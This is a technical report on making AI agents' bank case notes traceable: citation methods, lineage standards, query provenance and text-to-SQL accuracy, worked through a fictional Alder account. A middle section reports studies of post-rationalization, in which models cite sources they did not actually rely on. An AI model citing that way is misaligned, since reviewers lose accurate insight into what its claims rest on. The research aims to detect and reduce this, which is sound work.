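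PROV also has a relation called derivation, which records that one entity influenced the making of another. W3C warns that using an entity while making another doesn't prove derivation. An agent may open a register entry and then write the sentence from something else. Even derivation doesn't show that the entry supports the sentence. Wang and colleagues' survey points out that PROV has no relation for one item supporting or contradicting another, because it records how things came about and does not compare their contents. The survey also ranks links by origin, and the weakest are those the agent declares itself, including the citations it writes. A bank should store the origin with each link so that a reviewer can distinguish a lookup the system logged from a source the model named.

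OpenLineage covers similar ground for data systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant open standard for collecting lineage. A job is a named process, a run is one execution of it, and datasets are what it reads and writes. Two features make it too coarse for case notes unless a bank adds detail:

- For databases, a dataset should be a whole table. A standard record of the Alder query would lead to the transactions table, not to the 14 deposits.
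- By default, every input counts as a source of every output. If one step reads two registers and writes one fact from each, the record shows four links, of which two are false.

In *Toward More Precise Lineage*, Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues propose an extension that lets software state exactly which input fed which output. According to OpenLineage's documentation, programs that find these explicit links should not infer any others.

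Several projects have extended the two standards to agents' tool calls. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) added tool executions, prompts, model calls and responses to PROV, so that people can trace a wrong decision back to the input that led to it. They demonstrated it on a metal 3D-printing workflow in which an agent's decision about each layer affects the next, although the live connection to the sensors was still under development. The arbit library writes one OpenLineage event for each tool call, naming the agent and the tool and recording whether the call went through or was blocked. NovaFabric works with both standards.

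Tool-call records stop when the model starts writing, so they don't show which result supports which claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) links factual spans within a sentence to the tool results behind them. *LMLineage* (2026) compares the agent's text with its sources and can attribute part of the text to the model's own knowledge. Without that option, a method has to assign every sentence to some source. In its tests on 71 sentences from Chinese web answers, comparing each sentence with every line of the sources was slower and less accurate overall than a simpler search. With so many comparisons, some lines matched by chance. A bank that reconstructs links afterwards by looking for similar text should expect the same kind of false matches.

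### Why an agent's own summary is not evidence

During a long investigation, an agent summarises what it has read, and in later steps it may have only the summary to work from. Suppose its working notes contain the line "Alder's director was disqualified in 2021", and the agent repeats this in the case note, citing the working notes. The cited item exists and supports the sentence word for word, so the citation passes both tests. But when the agent wrote the notes, it merged records about two different men called Daniel Okafor. A reviewer could notice this in the original records, but the link leads only to the notes, which don't show the error.

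Souza and colleagues describe the general problem of errors spreading when one agent's output becomes another's input. Errors can also spread from one case to the next. Torres and colleagues let their system cite similar past cases and investigators' notes, and one of their quality measures accepts a past case in place of a customer or transaction record. If an agent wrote the earlier note and got the director wrong, the note for the next case can cite the mistake as established fact. A third note can then cite both, and they will look like separate sources even though the second copied its error from the first.

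A claim about a customer must link to the original record, even if the agent found that record through summaries. The bank can store summaries under the source type "agent output" and have the software reject them as evidence for such claims. Similarly, the agent can use a search tool's AI-written answer to find pages, but the claim must link to the pages themselves. An old case note is good evidence of the bank's own actions, such as closing an alert on Alder in November 2025, but it does not prove that the reasons for closing the alert were true.

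## Attaching citations while the note is being written

Once the evidence items are stored, the agent has to link its sentences to them, which it can do before, during or after writing. The timing affects which errors go undetected. Sentence (d) of the Alder note, "At onboarding the customer expected £20,000 of cash a month", is a good test case. Suppose the onboarding form is item ALDER-0412-E03 and has the line "Cash: £20,000" under the heading "Expected monthly receipts". Two pages later, the form gives Alder's overdraft limit, which is also £20,000.

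### Writing first and finding sources afterwards

In post-hoc citation, the agent writes the whole note without citations. A second pass splits the note into claims, searches the case file for text that resembles each claim and attaches the best match. For sentence (d), the search should return the cash line on the form.

A bank can search for evidence after each sentence is written without changing how its existing agent writes, and can even do this for notes written by staff. The weakness is that the finished sentence may already be wrong. If the agent wrote £26,000 by mistake, the search would still return the closest text, and the wrong figure would get a citation unless another step checked whether that text supported it. The search could also return the overdraft limit because the amount matches.

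Matching numbers to their sources by value alone works badly. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested a program that linked numbers in basketball reports to any statistic with the same value. Only 35% to 46% of the links were correct. Bank records also repeat values, especially round amounts, so a search has to take the surrounding words into account.

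The AI developer Cohere offers post-hoc citation as a setting. According to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the default mode, "accurate", finishes the answer before adding citations. "Accurate" here describes how precisely the citations line up with the words of the answer, not whether the source supports them. The "fast" mode adds citations during writing, and Cohere warns that they may be slightly less relevant. The sample code under the "accurate" heading sets the mode to "fast", so a developer who copies it will get "fast" mode by mistake.

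### Citing from a labelled bundle of evidence

The agent can instead cite as it writes. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, describes the process, which for sentence (d) would go as follows:

1. Software gives the model the evidence as blocks of text, each with a short identifier. Block E03-2 contains the heading "Expected monthly receipts" and the cash line, and block E03-5 contains the overdraft limit.
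2. The model writes the sentence and puts a marker containing "E03-2" after it.
3. Software finds the marker, looks up the block and shows the reader a link.

OpenAI recommends blocks as the default citation unit because they are easier for models to cite than line ranges and more useful to readers than whole documents. It also advises developers to stay close to the marker format its models were trained on. Unfamiliar formats lead to more mistakes, particularly when the model's reasoning is limited.

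A bank would need stricter versions of the guide's sample code and one of its prompts. The code checks that an identifier has the right form, but not that the block exists, so it would accept an invented "E09-1". It also skips malformed markers without a warning. The bank's software should look up every identifier in the case file and treat any failure, including a malformed marker, as an error. The prompt puts citations at the end of a paragraph, so the bank should use the version that puts them after the sentence or clause they support.

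### Citation functions from the model providers

Some providers handle the citation markers themselves. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a function that divides documents into sentences and lets the model cite one or more of them. The interface then copies the cited words from the document, so the model cannot misquote them. According to an Anthropic tutorial, the function never returns a citation to a document or location that the developer did not supply. This ensures that citations are valid but not that they support the claims, since the model can still cite the overdraft line.

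The functions described in Anthropic's *Search results* probably suit agents better. The agent's own tools return blocks of text labelled with any stable identifier, so a bank can use ALDER-0412-E03 as the label. In OpenAI's *File search* and Google's *File Search*, the developer instead uploads documents and the provider's tool searches them.

| Function | What the citation gives | Problem for case notes |
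| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, documents | The exact sentences, with a page number for PDFs | It can't cite scans that have no extractable text |
| Anthropic, search results | A whole block and the bank's own identifier | Large blocks produce large citations |
| OpenAI, file search | A file and a position in the answer | The retrieved passages come only on request |
| Google, File Search | A file, sometimes with a page number | A response "may include" citations, so some may have none |
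| Cohere, documents | A document and the words in the answer that it supports | The bank has to split long documents itself |

None of these functions guarantees a citation for every claim. Anthropic tells developers to use their own code to check for missing citations, and warns that a prompt requesting only JSON, a common format for structured data, may produce few or none. Bank software often requests JSON because other programs can read it easily. As a workaround, Anthropic suggests requesting one line of ordinary text per field and converting the result to JSON afterwards.

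If Alder's form is a scanned PDF, the bank can run text recognition first and supply the result as blocks, keeping the heading and the cash line together.

When a search finds nothing, Anthropic suggests that the tool return plain text such as "No results found." Plain text outside a search result can't be cited, so sentence (e), on adverse media about Meridian, would have no evidence. The bank's tool should instead return the search log as a search result with its own identifier.

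The bank also needs its own evidence store whichever provider it uses. Google, for example, deletes the raw files after 48 hours and keeps only the data imported for searching.

### Selecting the evidence before writing

An agent can also choose its evidence before it writes anything. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages it wants to use, word for word. Software looks for each passage in the source documents and discards any it cannot find.
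2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each planned sentence.
3. The model writes a sentence from each group, and the group becomes the citation.

For sentence (d), the model would first copy the heading, the cash line and the date of the form, then group them and write the sentence from them. The overdraft limit would cause a problem only if the model copied it too.

Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini against a prompt that had the model cite whole documents while writing. The version that people evaluated merged the method's last two steps into one. Checking took people 22 seconds instead of 47 for summaries, and 35 instead of 59 for answers to questions. The citations fully supported 94.4% of sentences in the answers, compared with 87.6% for the other prompt, but 79.9% in the summaries, compared with 89.3%.

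Part of that drop is unsurprising, because a whole document is more likely to contain the support than a short extract. The missing details were often in the same sentence as the selected passage or in the one next to it. The model could still see that text when it wrote, so it was not working only from its selection. A bank could restrict the model to its selection by removing everything else from its input before the final step. The selection would then need to include headings as well.

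The extra steps make this method slower and more expensive, but the bank also gets a list of the items that the agent retrieved and decided not to use. A reviewer can check this list for evidence against the note's conclusions.

### Letting software fill in the values

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' own method, SymGen, keeps the model from typing the values at all. The model writes a sentence with placeholders that name data fields:

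> At onboarding the customer expected {form.expected_cash} of cash a month.

Software replaces the placeholder with £20,000 and links the figure to its source field. The model can't turn £20,000 into £26,000 because it never writes the number. Placeholders can also contain calculations, which is useful for totals.

In the direct version of the method, the model writes the placeholders straight away. In the indirect version, it first writes ordinary text and then replaces the values with placeholders, which uses about twice as much output. The direct version seems safer for case notes because, in the indirect version, the model may build an argument around a wrong figure in its first draft, and correcting the figure later won't correct the argument.

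In the basketball reports, more than 99% of the placeholders named the right field. Depending on the model and the task, between none and 4% of outputs named a field that did not exist, and the software printed "undefined" in its place. A bank should stop any note with this error from going out, but the error is easy to see.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out that the words around a placeholder can still be wrong. If the form gave £20,000 as expected cash per year, the sentence above would still read "a month" next to a correctly linked figure. The bank can reduce this risk by making the period a placeholder too. The method also needs data stored in fields. Transactions and register entries already have them, but a person or program has to extract them from an onboarding form.

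Their user study gives an early indication of how much the links help readers. Sixty people checked basketball reports written with GPT-4, some with links on the figures and some without. The researchers had created errors by replacing one placeholder with another whose value differed by at most two. People were 20% faster with the links but no better at finding the errors, and they felt 5% more confident in their answers.

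The type of error may explain part of this result. When the model names the wrong field, the figure and the link match, so the reader has to notice that the field itself is wrong. A reviewer who hovers over £20,000 in the Alder note and sees "overdraft limit" has the same task. For a bank, spending less time on each note would not make up for reviewers becoming more confident without catching more errors.

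### How citing during writing compares with citing afterwards

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of adding citations during writing and adding them afterwards. It uses four tasks: answering general questions (ALCE), answering questions about long documents (LongBench-Cite), finding the right scientific reference (REASONS), and finding evidence about factual claims (FEVER). Nearly all the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

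The correctness score combines the share of citations that were correct with the share of the correct citations that the method found. Coverage is the share of the correct citations that appeared in the response. The table gives results for the most elaborate method of each kind.

| Task | Citing during writing: correctness | Citing during writing: coverage | Citing afterwards: correctness | Citing afterwards: coverage |
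| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |
| FEVER | 94% | 27% | 77% | 74% |

Adding citations afterwards was also faster on every task, taking about 6 seconds instead of 17 on ALCE. Two expert annotators judged samples from all the methods. They found every claim properly supported in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. They also found that the rates of citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection were 37% and 41%, respectively. Both rates are far too high for a bank, though a current large model should do much better.

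Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with post-hoc citation, which adds sources after the text is written, in high-stakes work, and reserving citation during writing for strict checking of individual claims. Their detailed results weaken the first recommendation. The elaborate methods differ in more than timing, but when both timings used the same basic search for sources, correctness on ALCE was nearly equal, at 32% during writing and 34% afterwards. On FEVER, citing during writing scored 77%, against 67% afterwards.

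The advantage in coverage mostly remained, but it is hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define coverage almost the same way as recall, which is the share of correct citations that a method finds. Yet the elaborate method that cited during writing scored 88% for recall on FEVER and 27% for coverage.

A case note is high-stakes work, but it resembles FEVER more than general questions because the case file is small and most claims depend on one or two records. A missing citation also does less harm than a wrong one, because software can flag a claim that has no link. So it makes sense for the agent to cite while writing, then search for sources for any uncited claims in a second pass. The bank should label the links from the second pass so that a reviewer knows the agent found them afterwards.

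Access to the right sources also mattered more than when the citations were added. When citations were attached during writing, adding a search step raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%. If the onboarding form is missing from the bundle, no citation method can produce a good link for sentence (d).

*VeriCite* (2025) combines citing during writing with a later check. The model drafts an answer with citations, and the system then splits the draft into statements, tests whether the cited passages support each one, and removes those that fail. Removing statements is risky in a case note, where a true and important one may fail only because the agent cited the wrong line. A case-note system should instead return failed statements to the agent for correction and show the reviewer any that the agent can't fix.

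### When the model chooses a source to fit its answer

Citations added during writing can still be unfaithful, meaning that the model didn't actually rely on the cited source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for attaching a plausible source to an answer the model already has. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

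In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a better control. A model answered questions from five passages, citing one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences, added them to the end of a passage that sentence had not cited, and ran the same question again. The originally cited passage was still there, so a model that cited the passage it had relied on would have had no reason to change its citation.

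In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a fourth set based on other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, although 9.1% is closer to one in eleven. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 57%, because Wallat and colleagues used a much larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared.

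As a control, the researchers ran the test without the planted words and subtracted the result. This made no difference to the main figures, but it exposed a serious problem in another version of the test, where they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases without the planted words and in 79% to 90% of cases with them, so the planted words did not explain the high rate. A bank that tests its own agent this way needs the same control.

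Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original. One was significantly worse on the web questions, at 5.9% against the original's 2.9%. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The result makes sense because the training never rewarded the agents for citing the source they had used. If a supplier reports that training has made its agent more accurate, a bank shouldn't assume the citations have improved too.

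All four models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the agents could not run their own searches during the test. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the altered passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check individual cases by hand to see how often this applied.

Case files often contain repeated text that nobody planted. The onboarding form, a case note from last year and the agent's own summary might all contain the words "£20,000 of cash a month". An agent that cites the closest wording could choose any of them, including its own summary, which is another reason for software to reject the agent's output as evidence.

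van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to find out what triggers a citation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

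Whether the model added a citation depended on many of its parts, but one important cue was the same name appearing in both the document and the question. Changing the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question could switch the citation on or off, even though the question was identical in both runs. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that the model may use partly separate processes to find the answer and to trigger a citation.

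The study covers one small model and mostly very short documents, and it did not trace how the model produced the answer itself. But a name match is a bad cue for sentence (c), where the question is whether two records about a Daniel Okafor concern the same man. The irrelevant documents in the main experiment were about other subjects, so it is unknown how often the model would cite a document about a different person with the same name.

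### Does faithfulness matter if the source supports the claim?

For the person deciding on the Alder alert, it arguably doesn't matter whether the model relied on the form it cites. They need to know whether the customer expected £20,000 of cash a month, and the form shows that the customer did. Human investigators also write sentences from memory and look up the reference afterwards, and nobody objects if the reference is right.

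Faithfulness matters more when the bank considers the agent's work as a whole. If the agent writes a claim and then looks for a source that agrees with it, this does no harm while its guesses are right. But a wrong guess can also get a citation, perhaps to the overdraft limit, which affects how far the bank can trust the agent's later notes.

Faithfulness also matters when the bank has to trace a mistake. Suppose the bank discovers that its recognition software misread amounts on a batch of forms, and it wants to find every note that relied on those amounts. If an agent took a figure from one of the misread forms but cited a different document, a search of the citations will miss the agent's note.

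Khan and Bhuyan argue that post-rationalization is worse than an ordinary error because a careful reader can open the source, find the words and be reassured. That is true of the cartoon example, but a reader who also asked whether a cartoon summary was a sensible source for a film's cast would have noticed the problem. Reviewers of case notes can likewise check whether the type of source suits the claim, as well as whether the wording matches.

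A bank can therefore require support for every claim and test the agent's faithfulness on a sample of cases, for instance by removing the cited item and running the agent again. Using placeholders also helps, because a placeholder guarantees that the £20,000 in the note came from the linked field, although the model may still have chosen that field for a poor reason.

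## Tracing totals, counts and ratios back to queries and transactions

The agent selected rows from the bank's transactions table, counted 14, and added up their amounts to get the £118,400 in sentence (a). Unlike the £20,000 on the onboarding form, this total has no field to link to.

Citing the 14 transaction identifiers lets a program fetch the amounts, add them up again and catch a wrong sum. But the total can also be wrong because of rows that are not on the list. The agent may have missed a fifteenth deposit, or the bank may have reversed one of the 14 with a separate entry that the agent never selected. To check for either, a reviewer needs to know how the agent chose the rows.

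### Where-, why- and how-provenance

Database researchers call the lineage of a query result its provenance. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes where-provenance, the location from which the query extracted a value, from why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether the result exists. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) adds how-provenance, which also records how the query combined the source data.

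The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) defines where-provenance for a single cell, meaning one column of one row. If the agent looks up one deposit of £8,200, the where-provenance of that figure is the amount cell in the deposit's row. A total has no such cell because the query calculates it instead of copying it.

Why-provenance consists of "witnesses", sets of source rows sufficient to produce a result. Any one of the 14 deposits is a witness for the claim that Alder paid in some cash in March. The total depends on all 14 and on how the query combined them.

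How-provenance records how a query combined source rows to produce a result. Green and colleagues give each source row a token, such as r or s, and attach an expression made of these tokens to each result. Multiplication means the query used rows together, and addition means it had alternative ways to reach the result. In one of their examples, two results have the same contributing rows, r and s, but the expression is 2r² + rs for the first and 2s² + rs for the second. If row s turns out to be unreliable, setting s to 0 leaves 2r² for the first result and 0 for the second. Only the first result survives without s, which a list of contributing rows could not show.

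Totals needed a further step. With tokens on rows alone, the database would have to store a separate total for every possible selection of rows, and 14 deposits allow 16,384 selections. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, solved this by pairing each token with the value it contributes. For three of Alder's deposits, the total looks like this:

> d₁ ⊗ £9,600 + d₂ ⊗ £8,200 + d₃ ⊗ £8,600

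The symbol ⊗ keeps a token and an amount together until someone gives the token a number. Setting all three tokens to 1 counts each deposit once and gives £26,400. Setting d₁ to 0 removes the first deposit and gives £16,800 without rerunning the query. The expression has one term per deposit, so it stays manageable for a long account history.

The same notation exposes double counting. Suppose the agent joins the deposits to a table of people authorised to use the account, and Alder has two, a₁ and a₂. The joined table contains every deposit twice. The first term becomes (d₁·a₁ + d₁·a₂) ⊗ £9,600, which comes to £19,200, and the total of the three deposits doubles to £52,800. A list of deposit identifiers would still have three entries, and adding up their amounts would show that the total was wrong, but the expression also shows that each deposit was counted once for each authorised person.

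None of this helps with rows the query left out. Green and colleagues treat a filter as multiplication by 1 if a row passes and by 0 if it fails, so a failed row disappears from the expression. If the agent's query selects only entries of the type "cash deposit", even the complete how-provenance of £118,400 includes no reversal entries.

A rule that depends on a total, such as "flag any account with ten or more cash deposits", cannot be checked until the tokens have values, so Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the comparison itself in the expression. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) handles such conditions with a simpler algebra and comes with ProvSQL, an open database extension. With this kind of provenance, a bank could remove one deposit and see whether the account would still meet the rule.

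The bank hardly needs the algebra for a case note with 14 deposits. It can store the query and the rows and have a program repeat the calculation. It must keep both the query and the rows because, as Cheney and colleagues show, two queries that always return the same result can have different provenance.

### What to store with a computed figure

A computed claim should have its own evidence item, built around the query. For sentence (a), the query could look like this in SQL, the standard language for database queries:

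```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), SUM(amount)
FROM transactions
WHERE account_id = :account
  AND type = 'CASH_DEPOSIT'
  AND deposit_time >= :start
  AND deposit_time < :end
```

The words with colons are parameters, which the software fills in when it runs the query. The rest of the item, with invented values, would be as follows.

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | ALDER-0412-E12 |
| Meaning of the figure | Cash deposits by date of deposit, including any that the bank later reversed |
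| Parameters | Alder's current account, from 3 March 2026, before 29 March 2026 |
| Data snapshot | Transactions table, version 88214, loaded 9 April 2026, 04:00 UTC |
| Rows included | 14 rows, with identifier, amount, deposit time and booking date |
| Excluded by the type filter | Reversal of cash deposit: 1 row, £9,600. All other types: listed, with a count and total for each |
| Excluded by the date filter | Alder's other cash deposits in 2026, listed |
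| Excluded by the account filter | Cash deposits to other accounts in Alder's name: none |
| Result | 14 deposits, £118,400.00 |
| Rounding rule | No rounding of amounts |

The exact end date matters because a query "to 28 March" can include all of that day or stop at midnight as it begins. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026) instructed their model to use a range that stops just before the following day, as the query above does. If the agent instead asks for times between 3 March and 28 March, a database such as PostgreSQL takes the second date as midnight at the start of that day. The query would then omit a deposit made at 11:20 on 28 March without producing an error.

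The bank can't store every row that a filter excluded, since the account filter alone excludes nearly every transaction at the bank. A workable rule is to store only the rows that fail a single filter and, if that is the account filter, only those from the customer's other accounts. This keeps the list short and still includes the reversal, which has the right account and date but the wrong type.

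The snapshot should also identify the process that loaded the table, because that process may have changed the data. When Rao and colleagues worked with 8.6 million Chicago crime records, their loading process replaced each missing date with the most frequent date in the same year. They warn that counts by date include these invented values. If a bank filled in missing deposit times this way, the March total would still match when recomputed, even though some of the dates behind it were invented. The item should therefore mark any value that the loading process supplied.

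The 83.6% in sentence (b) needs an item that refers to the items for the £99,000 and the £118,400 and gives the division. Software should check that both amounts come from compatible snapshots. The item should also have a rounding rule, such as using one decimal place in the note and the unrounded value for any threshold.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Even when the right total is stored, the agent can still type a wrong one in the note, such as £114,800. SymGen's placeholders avoid this by having software write the number. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a protocol developed at the World Bank in which the model writes the number and software checks it before display.

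The protocol starts from a list of structured claims, each with seven parts: an identifier, an indicator, an entity, a time, a reference value, a unit and further details such as the dataset version. For sentence (a), these would be ALDER-0412-E12, cash deposits by date of deposit, Alder's current account, 3 to 28 March 2026, 118,400, pounds, and the snapshot. The steps are then:

1. The software gives the model the claims it has retrieved.
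2. The model writes its text and puts each number inside a tag that contains the claim's identifier.
3. A verifier looks up the identifier and compares the written number with the reference value, following a matching policy.
4. The display adds a mark to numbers that pass and a warning to those that fail. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

Only the display can mark a number as verified. If the model types a tick or the word "verified" next to a number, the number's status doesn't change. A number also stays unverified if its identifier is unknown or the comparison fails, so tagging errors can prevent a number from being marked but can't cause it to be marked.

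Solatorio defines four matching policies, which an application can combine.

| Policy | Accepted for a stored £118,400 | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | £118,400 | It rejects reasonable rounding |
| Rounded, here to the nearest thousand | £118,000 | It also accepts £118,300 |
| Alias | £118.4K | The bank has to list the permitted abbreviations |
| Tolerance, here 10%, with a word such as "about" | About £120,000 | It also accepts "about £108,800" |

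The rounding policy can miss errors because the verifier rounds both the written number and the stored one before comparing them. A miscopied £118,300 passes, for example, because both numbers become £118,000. A bank should round only the stored value and require the written number to match the result. The exact policy can be too strict for ordinary prose. In Solatorio's demonstration, the source gives growth in the Philippine economy as 5.69201612823412%, the model writes 5.69%, and the display shows a warning. For case notes, exact matching for amounts and a fixed number of decimals for percentages would probably cause the fewest problems.

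The protocol has limits, most of which Solatorio acknowledges. It depends on the model to tag its numbers, and Solatorio mentions early experiments with "reasonable recall" but gives no figures. A bank could have its software hold back any note with an untagged number, although this would miss amounts in words, such as "nearly all of the cash". The protocol also compares only values and doesn't check the model's reasoning, so a sentence that wrongly described the £118,400 as wire transfers would still get the mark. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark to mean that everything around the number is correct too.

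Solatorio leaves totals and ratios to future work, proposing to verify a fixed calculation over claims that already have reference values. The evidence item for sentence (a) fills part of this gap because the bank can treat the stored query's result as the reference value. The mark then means that the number in the note equals that result.

### Three totals from one account

Suppose the bank has a rule to escalate a case if the customer sends at least 90% of the cash elsewhere within two days. According to sentence (b), Alder sent on 83.6%, so the rule does not apply and the agent recommends closing the alert.

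The bank reversed one of the 14 deposits, for £9,600, on 17 March. Alder made an £8,200 deposit on Saturday 28 March, but the bank booked it on Monday 30 March. So the agent can reasonably count the cash in several ways.

| Which deposits count | Deposits | Total | Share wired (£99,000) | 90% rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made from 3 to 28 March | 14 | £118,400 | 83.6% | Not met |
| Made from 3 to 28 March and not reversed | 13 | £108,800 | 91.0% | Met |
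| Booked from 3 to 28 March and not reversed | 12 | £100,600 | 98.4% | Met |

Each of the three totals is correct for its own query. Rerunning the query would give the same figure to the penny, and a display using Proof-Carrying Numbers would mark all three as verified. Recomputing a figure checks the arithmetic but not whether the query was the right one to run, and here the choice of query determines whether the bank escalates the case.

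A fourth version counts by booking date and keeps the reversed deposit. This gives a total of £110,200, of which Alder wired 89.8%. That does not meet the rule unless the software first rounds to a whole percentage, 90%. This version has 13 deposits, the same number as the £108,800 version, so a reviewer who compared only the counts would see no difference.

The second row is probably the best reading for this rule. If a cashier credited the £9,600 to Alder by mistake, Alder never had that cash to send on. The Saturday deposit should count because the rule concerns what the customer did, and Alder paid the money in on the 28th. Someone comparing the note with a bank statement would need the booking date instead. If the reversal happened instead because Alder asked for the cash back after a question from the cashier, the £9,600 should still stay out of the total, but the note should describe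 what happened.

A reviewer can weigh these choices only if the note states them. Sentence (a) could read: "From 3 to 28 March 2026, by date of deposit, the account received 13 cash deposits totalling £108,800, not counting a £9,600 deposit that the bank reversed on 17 March." This version is longer, but the reviewer can judge the definition without reading SQL.

### How often models write the wrong query

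Published accuracy for models that turn questions into database queries ranges from about 10% to over 90%. Much of the difference seems to come from how much the model has to find out for itself.

*LuthorSQL* (2026) is near the top of that range. One of its tests used eight new databases of public data on subjects such as house prices, earthquakes and traffic crashes. Claude Opus answered 92.1% of the questions correctly. That score includes 13 questions that checkers had rejected, all counted as misses. The questions often named the columns or codes to use, which a request to investigate Alder would not do.

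A test closer to banking gave lower results. In *ESQ-Bench*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built artificial company databases. The two hardest were a core banking system with 177 tables and an insurance system with 168. The banking system has four overlapping concepts for a customer (customer, party, client and counterparty), as often happens after several generations of software. On these two databases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 55.1% of the questions correctly. Some of its queries failed to run, and 68.7% of those that ran gave the right result.

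GPT-4o, an older model, failed 243 times across all the databases, and in 170 of those cases the query ran but returned the wrong result. These failures are the dangerous ones for a bank because nothing alerts the agent or the reviewer. Mishra and colleagues also report "silent divergence" rates above 90% among correct answers, but these are not error rates, because they mostly count queries that reached the right result with different SQL from the reference.

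Rao and colleagues found that repairing failed queries does not solve this problem. One version of their agent checked each query before running it and sent any error message back to the model. This repaired all 160 failures the check caught, so every query ran. With the best prompt, about four of the 96 questions in each round still got a query that ran but gave a wrong result. The model, gpt-oss-120b, also sometimes miscopied a number from the result into its written answer. The step that wrote the answer received only the first ten rows of a result. An agent with the same design would see only ten of Alder's 14 deposits, so the database must calculate their total.

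Accuracy is lowest when the model has to search a large collection for the right data or rules. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) used over two thousand tables from Statistics Netherlands, in which codes stand for most categories. The model had to find the right table and codes before it could write a query. GPT-6 did best in English but got the exact answer only 10% of the time. It scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct data, so its queries often came close. In *EntSQL* (2026), where models worked from long documents of business rules, the best average accuracy was 15.9%.

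An agent that always uses one familiar transactions table has a much easier task than this, but an agent with access to the bank's whole data warehouse may not.

Earlier results show a similar drop. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 91.2% on a standard set of questions to 21.3% on Spider 2.0, which uses company databases. Some of those failures may be due to mistakes in the answer key. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had experts examine one version of Spider 2.0 and part of BIRD, another widely used benchmark, and found errors in 62.8% and 52.8% of the annotations, respectively. A bank should therefore treat published rates as a rough guide and test its agent on its own data.

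Most benchmarks also avoid the difficulty in the Alder example. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) points out that a question with two defensible readings has no single correct query, so a benchmark must either leave it out or pick one reading arbitrarily. In its own tests, which include such questions, ordinary systems wrote valid SQL, but their business answers were reliable only 27.5% to 30.0% of the time.

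The strongest current models handle some of these cases much better. *Era by Eon* (2026) tested 12 agents on company records, and they correctly answered one question involving conflicting amounts in 7 of 36 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all six of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra gave the other correct answer. One question is weak evidence of how often Fable would choose the right total for Alder, but a bank's choice of model could clearly matter.

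### Approved definitions and fixed queries

The simplest remedy is to write down what each figure means. For Alder, the cash total might be defined as "deposits by date of deposit, excluding any that the bank has reversed."

Rumiantsau and Fokeev measured the effect of such a document on 100 questions about a retail database. Given only the database's structure, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly. Adding a four-kilobyte document with definitions and conventions raised this to between 67.7% and 68.7%, which still left nearly a third of the answers wrong. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells software for managing definitions. *AgentOnto* (2026) found a larger effect with more preparation. Its system, which builds a structured set of business concepts in advance, averaged 87.5% on two datasets, compared with 55.0% for the best of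 four other methods.

A model can be given a definition and still not follow it, so software should also enforce the definition. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system in which a program checks each query before it runs. The program checks that the query uses the approved formula, permitted joins and required filters, and that it counts at the right level. In one of the paper's examples, a query wrongly counts each line on a repair order as a separate repair order. The equivalent error at a bank would be counting two ledger entries for one deposit as two deposits. If a query breaks a rule, the model can revise it up to three times or decline to answer.

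The required filters and access limits held on all four models that Pillai tested, partly because the evaluation used the same checks as the system. The models still sometimes failed to recognise that a question was ambiguous or that a figure had no approved definition, which filters cannot fix. Using the system also took about five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as asking the model directly.

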